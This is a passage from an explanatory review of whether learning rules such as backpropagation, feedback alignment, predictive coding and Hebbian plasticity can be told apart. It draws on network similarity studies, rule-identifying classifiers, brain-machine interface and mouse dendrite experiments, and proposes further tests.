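At LOC, backpropagation, predictive coding and the spike-timing rule all scored higher than the untrained network, and feedback alignment was borderline. Backpropagation's lead over the untrained network held up when Leutenegger standardised each unit's activity. The trained rules did not differ significantly from one another, but this does not show that they learned the same features. The difference between backpropagation and feedback alignment was 0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0.010, so the true difference could be larger than backpropagation's entire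 score of 0.008.

#### A withdrawn finding in the companion study

Leutenegger's companion study of May 2026, *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment Across Biologically Plausible Learning Rules*, followed the same kind of network through training. It originally reported that backpropagation destroyed most of the network's similarity to V1, while predictive coding and the spike-timing rule preserved much more of it.

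In August, Leutenegger withdrew that finding because of a programming error. Networks trained by the two local rules had rescaled each batch of test images using that batch's own statistics, while the other networks used stored statistics from training. With the error fixed, predictive coding lost more similarity than backpropagation (0.040 against 0.031). A later note adds that whether training reduces similarity depends on the analysis, since with standardised units the network trained by backpropagation is closer to V1 than the untrained one.

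The same error had affected the fMRI comparison. Fixing it lowered predictive coding's V1 score from 0.039 to 0.012, a larger change than any difference between the trained rules in the corrected table.

### Accuracy, architecture and starting weights

Even with a sound measure, researchers comparing representations between rules must control for at least three other influences. The first is accuracy, which ranged from 38.8% to 75.0% in Leutenegger's study. Feedback alignment's low V1 score there may therefore reflect poor learning in a convolutional network rather than anything specific to random feedback. In the earlier comparison of nonlinear direct feedback alignment with monkey recordings, similarity to the brain rose with accuracy under both rules. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing networks when they reach the same accuracy during training.

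Even with random weights, convolution and pooling make similar images produce similar activity, so a high similarity score between two trained networks may come from their shared architecture. An untrained copy provides a baseline, but it needs the same processing as the trained networks, including how it normalises its activity. The baseline score can also depend on the layer. The untrained network's first fully connected layer scored 0.102 at V1, almost twice as much as the convolutional layer that Leutenegger had chosen to represent that area.

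The networks trained with feedback alignment or the spike-timing rule started with weights about 2.4 times as large as those of the other networks, so the untrained network is a matched control only for backpropagation and predictive coding. The scale of the starting weights can also determine how much the features change during training, so two networks trained with the same rule may form different representations just because their starting scales differ.

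Naming a network after a learning rule can also be misleading. Leutenegger used predictive coding and the spike-timing rule only in the convolutional layers and trained the fully connected layers above them by backpropagation. In the predictive coding network, the first layer's weights changed by only about 2% of their starting size, and the third layer's weights did not change at all. The network's 56.7% accuracy and its brain scores are therefore weak evidence about what predictive coding learns.

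### What a similarity score can show about mechanism

Once those influences are controlled, similarity scores can count against a theory that two learning rules produce the same representations. The theory is wrong for the architecture and task tested if networks trained by the two different rules are much less alike than networks trained by the same rule.

A high CKA score is much weaker evidence that two networks learned in the same way. In the lazy limit, hidden activities barely change during training, so networks that start from the same weights have a CKA close to 1 in every hidden layer, whichever rule trains them. But gradient descent uses every layer to learn, while direct feedback alignment uses only the output layer, so their effective kernels differ and the networks can generalise differently.

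The final activities also don't show the order in which the network learned, how the errors reached each layer, or how the network would respond if its targets changed. Measurements taken during training retain some of this information, and researchers have trained classifiers to identify a learning rule from such measurements.

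## Can measurements show which rule a network or a brain uses?

Neuroscientists trying to identify a brain's learning rule have only partial recordings and no known answer to check against. Researchers who train an artificial network know its learning rule because they chose it. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) therefore used artificial networks to find out which measurements could identify a rule.

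They trained 1,056 networks, each with one of four rules: gradient descent with momentum, Adam, feedback alignment, or information alignment, which adjusts its feedback weights during training. Each network had one of ten architectures and learned one of four tasks: labelling ImageNet photographs, labelling CIFAR-10 images, self-supervised learning on ImageNet, or recognising spoken words in background noise.

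At 21 points in training, Nayebi and colleagues measured each layer's weights, its activities, and how strongly its outputs responded to small changes in its inputs. They summarized each measurement with statistics such as the mean, median and variance, then trained classifiers to identify the learning rule from how these statistics changed. The classifiers received no information about the task or the architecture.

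Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it hardly ever mistook one rule for another. It did about equally well when given only weights, only activities or only input responses. Most of the classifiers' mistakes were between Adam and gradient descent with momentum, which follow the same gradient. In residual networks, the classifiers easily separated information alignment from gradient descent with momentum even though the two reached similar ImageNet accuracy, so differences in task performance don't explain the classifiers' success.

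Each example was a single layer, so a random split of the data could put layers from one network in both the training set and the test set. When Nayebi and colleagues instead held out every network of one architecture, the random forest was only slightly less accurate. It did worse on unseen tasks, especially when it had to generalise from supervised to self-supervised learning, or from deep networks on large tasks to shallow ones on CIFAR-10. A classifier trained on artificial networks and applied to a brain would have to generalise to a new architecture and a new task at once.

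Accuracy also depended on when the measurements were taken. With the same number of snapshots, the random forest did better when they were 25 passes through the data apart than when they were 5 apart. It did worse when it learned from one third of the network's training and had to identify rules from another third. Earlier work failed to distinguish many of the candidate rules using average responses from adult monkeys passively viewing images, so recordings probably have to cover the period of learning.

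### Why activity survived noise better than weights

Real recordings are noisy and cover few neurons. To imitate this, Nayebi and colleagues added random noise to measurements from an 18-layer residual network and discarded most of its units. The classifiers only had to distinguish feedback alignment from information alignment. According to the Stanford AI Lab's summary of the study, these rules differ starkly, so failure to separate them would suggest a limit on identifying rules in general.

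Statistics of the activities were the most reliable at every level of noise and sampling, while those of the weights and input responses quickly became less reliable. Nayebi and colleagues concluded that electrode recordings from several hundred neurons, taken at wide intervals during learning, may be enough to identify a rule. Images of synapses would have to be much less noisy to be useful.

They don't derive a reason for the difference, but scale probably accounts for part of it. A common initialisation method gives the weights of a 3 × 3 convolution with 256 input channels a standard deviation of about 0.03, while normalisation keeps the standard deviation of the activities close to 1. The weakest noise in the test had a standard deviation of 0.5, so it would make up over 99% of the measured variance of these weights but only about 20% of the measured variance of the activities. The ranking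 could therefore change if the instruments' noise were proportional to the size of what they measure.

The rules also came with different settings. In the residual networks, the base learning rate was 0.125 for information alignment and 0.001 for feedback alignment, which also used Adam to scale its steps. The classifiers may have detected these settings as well as the type of feedback. A classifier can also only return one of the four rules it was trained on, even if a brain uses a fifth. None of the four was purely Hebbian, because plain Hebbian learning fails to train networks of this kind.

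### Using an interface with a known readout

In ordinary behaviour, nobody knows how much each neuron contributes to the outcome, so nobody can calculate the gradient. A brain-machine interface (also called a brain-computer interface) removes this obstacle because the experimenter chooses the formula, called the decoder, that converts the activity of recorded neurons into an output such as the position of a cursor.

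Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022), in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, showed in simulations how a known decoder could separate two kinds of learning. Write the decoder as a matrix D, so that activities h produce the output Dh, and let r be the output error. Leaving out the eligibility traces, the average updates to the weights between the recorded neurons are

ΔW ∝ M r hᵀ (supervised learning)

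ΔW ∝ Dᵀ r hᵀ (reinforcement learning)

The supervised rule needs a matrix M that estimates how each neuron affects the cursor. The brain has no direct access to the decoder (another instance of the weight transport problem), so M will differ from Dᵀ, and the updates will deviate from the gradient in a predictable direction.

The reinforcement rule doesn't need such an estimate. Each neuron's activity varies randomly, and the rule strengthens whatever variation came before a higher reward. The reward is one number for the whole network, but because each neuron varies independently, the average update follows the true gradient, although single updates are very noisy.

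Suppose the decoder reads only the first of two neurons, so D = (1, 0), and M = (0.6, 0.8). If the output is too low, reinforcement learning predicts an average change in activity along (1, 0), and supervised learning predicts one along (0.6, 0.8). An observed change of (0.7, 0.7) has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the reinforcement prediction and 0.99 to the supervised one, so it favours supervised learning.

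Portes and colleagues applied this idea to recurrent networks that moved a cursor to one of four targets. After the networks had learned the task with one decoder, the researchers switched to another and let the networks relearn the task. They used the activity before and after relearning to estimate how the network's typical movement from one activity pattern to the next had changed, and compared this change with the two predictions. They also showed that an experimenter could estimate M by relating activity to cursor movements before the switch.

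The method identified the correct rule under a fairly wide range of conditions, but it had trouble in these cases:

- M was already close to the new decoder, or became close to it during training, so the two predictions were nearly the same.
- A network used reinforcement learning, but strong feedback about the cursor dominated its activity.
- A network used supervised learning, and its noise varied in only a few directions.

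The method separates biased rules from unbiased ones. A match with the reinforcement prediction would not rule out exact backpropagation through the decoder, which would also use Dᵀ. Portes and colleagues expect that applying the method to real data would require recording many neurons for a long time, and that several kinds of learning might occur at once in different places.

### Teaching signals in mouse dendrites

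Francioni, Tang and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used a real brain-computer interface to look for signals tailored to individual neurons. They described the experiment in a preprint, *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (2025). *Nature* published the study in February 2026, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences in *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* (2026).

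The experiment used layer 5 pyramidal neurons, whose cell bodies lie deep in the cortex. Each has a long apical dendrite that rises towards the surface and branches into a tuft. Input from the senses and lower areas arrives mainly near the cell body, while feedback arrives mainly at the tuft. According to several theories, this separation lets a neuron receive a teaching signal without mixing it with ordinary input.

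#### The task

In each of the preprint's six mice, the researchers chose eight or ten active neurons in the retrosplenial cortex and randomly divided them into two equal groups, P+ and P−. The difference between the groups' average activity controlled the angle of a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in P+ neurons turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in P− neurons turned it away.

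A mouse had 28 seconds to reach the target and earn a drop of sugar water. The researchers set the target so that the activity they had recorded just before the task would have reached it in half of trials. Mice succeeded in an average of 63% of trials over the first eight days of training and 80% over the next six. P+ neurons stayed about as active as before, while P− neurons became less active. The two groups had started with the same frequency of activity and were intermingled in the tissue, so a general change in arousal cannot explain the difference.

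#### The dendritic signal

Francioni and colleagues used a fluorescent calcium indicator to record each neuron's apical dendrite at two heights, one near the cell body and one just below the tuft. They used the lower recording as a proxy for the neuron's output. Most events appeared at both heights, but their relative size varied.

For each neuron, the researchers fitted a line that predicted the size of the upper event from the size of the lower one, near the cell body. They measured the dendritic signal as the residual, which is how far the upper event lies above or below the line. If the line predicts 2.0 and the upper event measures 2.5, the residual is +0.5. By construction, the residual has no linear correlation with the lower event's size.

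The residuals contained some information about success. A classifier using residuals from the two seconds before a trial ended could tell successful trials from failures with 57% accuracy, compared with 49% for shuffled data. With residuals from the two seconds after the target or the timeout, its accuracy was 63%, compared with 52% for shuffled data.

The main test compared the two groups of neurons. Their dendrites should respond in the same way if the brain broadcasts one error signal to every neuron, and in opposite ways if the signals depend on each neuron's role. The table gives the average residuals, in standard deviations, for two-second windows in which the error was falling or rising. The last two columns come from other mice, in which light switched on inhibitory neurons that suppress the apical dendrites.

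| Error | P+ | P− | P+, dendrites inhibited | P−, dendrites inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.005 | −0.14 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Rising | −0.10 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

Dendritic events were relatively larger in P+ neurons when the error was falling and in P− neurons when it was rising. Francioni and colleagues report that the signs of these signals also predicted how the neurons' activity changed during learning.

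The differences are small, about 0.15 standard deviations. Their p-values are below one in a million, but these may be too low. The comparison for falling errors lists 292 P+ and 240 P− neurons, but six mice with at most five neurons per group can supply no more than 30 of each. The counts must include the same neurons measured on several days, and those measurements are not independent. The pattern also appeared in all six mice, which is more convincing. If each mouse were equally likely to show either pattern, all six would show the predicted one only 1.6% of the time.

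#### Blocking the signal

Inhibiting the dendrites removed the difference between the groups, and the mice did not learn. Their success rate was 51% early in training and 56% late, neither clearly different from chance, while the rate in ordinary mice rose from 63% to 80%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that learning requires something the inhibition disrupted.

But the inhibition also reduced the frequency of calcium events near the cell body by 79% and continued throughout the task, so it was not specific to teaching signals. Francioni and colleagues reset the target to suit the lower activity, which kept the initial difficulty similar, but much quieter neurons might still learn poorly for other reasons. A cleaner test would inhibit the dendrites only for brief periods, or change the sign of their signals without changing the neurons' overall activity.

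### Are the dendritic signals gradients?

The experiment is evidence for neuron-specific signals whose direction depends on each neuron's effect on the task. Backpropagation requires such signals, but so do other rules, and the measured signal differs from a gradient in one important respect.

Suppose each group has five neurons, the target difference in activity is 1.0 and the current difference is 0.6. With a squared loss, the output error is 0.4. Each P+ neuron has a weight of one fifth in its group's average, so its error signal is 0.4/5 = 0.08, and each P− neuron's is −0.08. If the difference rises to 0.8, the signals shrink to 0.04 and −0.04. They keep their signs until the mouse reaches the target, whether the error is rising or falling.

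In the dendrites, the two groups switched order depending on whether the error was rising or falling. Francioni and colleagues found that the residuals followed the rate of change of the error rather than the error itself. They note that this differs from classical backpropagation and may also fit target propagation, in which neurons receive a desired activity instead of an error. Prospective configuration, in which a predictive coding network first settles into the activities it should have after learning, also gives neurons something like a target. *Target learning rather than backpropagation explains learning in the mammalian neocortex* (2025), a conference abstract, describes a related theory in which learning reduces the feedback that neurons need to reach the desired activity.

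The dendritic signals might also have nothing to do with teaching. In this task, the error falls exactly when P+ activity rises relative to P− activity, so dendrites might just receive more input when nearby neurons with similar activity become more active. The simplest version of this explanation is less likely, because the dendritic pattern remained among neurons that were equally active near the cell body in both kinds of window. But the explanation is still possible, because neurons that did not control the pattern on the screen, but whose activity resembled that of P+ or P− neurons, showed the same dendritic signals as the group they resembled. Francioni and colleagues say it is still unclear how far the signals guide synaptic changes rather than moment-to-moment computation.

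Even a true gradient in these neurons would not show that the brain solves the weight transport problem, the hardest part of backpropagation. The interface read the neurons directly, so they were its output layer, and the gradient for an output neuron depends only on the output error and that neuron's own weight in the decoder. The weight transport problem first arises in the layer that feeds into these neurons.

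Feedback connections between cortical areas are a possible route for such errors. Fişek, Herrmann and colleagues (2023), in *Cortico-cortical feedback engages active dendrites in visual cortex*, showed that feedback from a higher visual area affects the apical dendrites of neurons in V1. The feedback was relatively suppressive when both areas represented the same part of the visual field and relatively facilitating when they represented different parts. One area can therefore influence dendrites in another in an organised way, but the study does not show that this influence carries an error. Francioni and colleagues leave open whether their signals came from higher areas, from chemicals such as dopamine or from the local circuit.

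### Dendrites during corrected movements

A study of ordinary movement found another dendritic signal that doesn't behave like a plain error. Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, trained mice to lick a spout on the left or right after a sound, then moved both spouts to the right. Mice that aimed for the right spout often hit the left one. On about half of these trials they corrected themselves with a second lick, and on the others they gave up or licked the wrong spout again.

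The researchers recorded tuft dendrites and cell bodies in the premotor cortex on alternate days. They measured the size of each population's activity along the direction that best separated correct trials from corrected ones. The table gives these sizes on a normalised scale.

| Trial | Tuft dendrites | Cell bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first lick | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| Missed, then corrected | 0.76 | 0.07 |
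| Missed, not corrected | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Both kinds of missed trial began with the same mistake, but the tufts responded strongly only when the mouse corrected it. A signal that reflected only the error should have appeared in both. The tufts' activity peaked about 200 milliseconds after the second lick made contact, which suggests that it did not cause the correction. The activity could have helped to store what the mouse had learned, but Scheib and colleagues did not disrupt it to test this.

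Their study and the interface experiment agree that dendrites can carry information that the cell body does not. The information differed between the two studies, but so did the brain area, the task and the method. Scheib and colleagues did not record the dendrites and cell bodies of the same neurons at the same time, so they could not calculate the residual for a single event.

### Connections that change during learning

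Dendritic recordings show possible teaching signals, but not the changes in connections that those signals might produce. In *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, Daie, Aitken and colleagues (2026) measured such changes in mouse motor cortex. In each session, one neuron controlled a motor that moved a water spout towards the mouse. Over the first 40 trials, that neuron's average response more than doubled, while the responses of most neighbouring neurons changed little.

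After each session, the researchers used light to activate groups of ten neurons and measured how the surrounding neurons responded. They repeated this with the same groups the next day and found which influences had grown stronger or weaker. The comparison covered six mice and about 82,000 pairs, each made up of a stimulated group and a neuron outside it.

On average, the influence had become stronger where activity had become more correlated during the task. The relationship was reliable but very weak, with a correlation of 0.06, so it accounted for less than 1% of the variation. The strongest changes involved neurons that were active before a trial began and whose activity predicted how the trial would go.

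Neurons that became active together also became more strongly connected, which looks Hebbian. However, Daie and colleagues found the same relationship in an artificial network trained with backpropagation through time. It appeared when learning changed the connections within the simulated motor cortex and was absent when learning changed only the inputs from other areas. The measurement can therefore help locate plasticity, but it can't distinguish a Hebbian rule from gradient descent. The stronger connections may also have caused the shared activity, since strengthening a connection makes the activity of the two neurons more correlated.

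When learning is regularised, gradient updates can look Hebbian near stationarity, which is another reason not to rule out an error-driven rule. However, synapses in the brain may not decay as weights do in an artificial network.

Daie and colleagues offer two explanations for why the changes were concentrated in neurons active before the trial. The brain may target these neurons because changing their connections strongly affects later activity. Such targeting would be a form of credit assignment. Or these neurons may simply be more plastic, for example because they receive more of a particular chemical signal. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

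### Plasticity that fits neither description

The best-studied example of a different rule comes from the hippocampus, where place cells fire when an animal is in a particular location. A single long burst of electrical activity in a neuron's dendrites, called a plateau potential, can turn the neuron into a place cell by strengthening inputs that were active within several seconds of the burst. Researchers call this behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity.

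*A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)* explains why BTSP is not just a slower version of spike-timing-dependent plasticity. The synaptic change depends on when the presynaptic neuron was active relative to the plateau potential, not on when the postsynaptic neuron fired. The plateau is triggered by a signal from the entorhinal cortex, which provides much of the hippocampus's input, and the timing of these signals is random to a first approximation.

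Like backpropagation, this rule combines presynaptic activity with a signal specific to the receiving neuron. But a plateau that occurs at random carries no information about how the neuron should change to improve behaviour.

The rule can also overwrite what a neuron has learned. According to *A generalized mathematical framework for the calcium control hypothesis*, a second plateau near the first shifts the neuron's preferred location, while one far enough away adds another preferred location. *Rapid formation of non-spatial hippocampal representations consistent with behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* extends the evidence from places to odours. It reports new odour responses after light was used to produce plateau-like events in single neurons of mice smelling odours. *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* notes that it is still unknown whether the same rule operates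 outside this part of the hippocampus.

A single neuron may also use several rules. In PsyPost's *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*, the researcher Wright explains that a synapse's plasticity rule depended on its location on the neuron. *Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity during associative learning* (2022) found that learning to fear a stimulus could separately change the responses of dendrites and cell bodies in the amygdala. These results make it harder to identify the brain's learning rule, because a classifier that returns one answer per network or brain area would average over the differences.

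### Experiments that could separate the rules

The fourth test is especially useful here because an experimenter can change what the task rewards while the neurons' activity is still the same.

In a hypothetical network, two neurons each receive an input of 1 through a weight of 0.5, so both have an activity of 0.5. An interface subtracts the second activity from the first, which gives an output of 0. The table shows the weight changes that three rules predict before learning alters the activity. The three-factor rule broadcasts the output error to both neurons.

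| Task | Gradient descent | Hebbian | Three-factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of 1 | 1 and −1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Target of −1 | −1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.5 and −0.5 |
| Target of 1, neurons' roles swapped | −1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Researchers can tell the Hebbian rule from both error-driven rules by changing the target. Swapping the neurons' roles distinguishes gradient descent from a broadcast error, because it reverses each neuron's effect on the output error but leaves the error itself the same. Neither change would distinguish backpropagation from the reinforcement rule that Portes and colleagues studied, which follows the same gradient on average. Researchers could distinguish those two by checking whether a neuron's weight changes depend on its own random variation just before a reward.

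In the experiment with the striped pattern, researchers could change the target by rewarding a different angle. The same activity would produce the same picture, so the mouse would see no change until it began to adapt. The researchers would need to measure the connections soon after the switch, for example with the method of Daie and colleagues. If they waited until learning had settled, even an error-driven rule could look Hebbian again. The rewards would also arrive at different moments and might themselves alter activity, so the researchers would have to compare periods with matching activity.

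The same interface could test whether the dendritic signals are gradients. If the experimenter held the pattern at a fixed distance from the target, the error would be constant, so a gradient would remain but a signal that follows the error's rate of change would disappear. The experimenter could also give the neurons decoder weights of 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, instead of putting them in two equal groups, to test whether the signals have the right sizes as well as the right signs. If the neurons' roles were then swapped, teaching signals should reverse before the neurons' activity does, whereas signals that come from groups of similarly active neurons should at first stay the same.

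Researchers can also test the synapse's response directly. *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (Jang, Flores and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether plasticity depends on how activity changes over time. In theory, these changes can closely approximate the backpropagated gradient, so a synapse could learn from an error without receiving it as a separate signal.

To test for errors that cross layers, researchers would have to record dendrites in neurons that affect the interface only through other neurons. They could first use light to measure how strongly each of these neurons drives the ones the interface reads, then reverse the decoder weights. Under backpropagation, the dendritic signals in the recorded neurons should also reverse, and their sizes should depend on the measured connection strengths.
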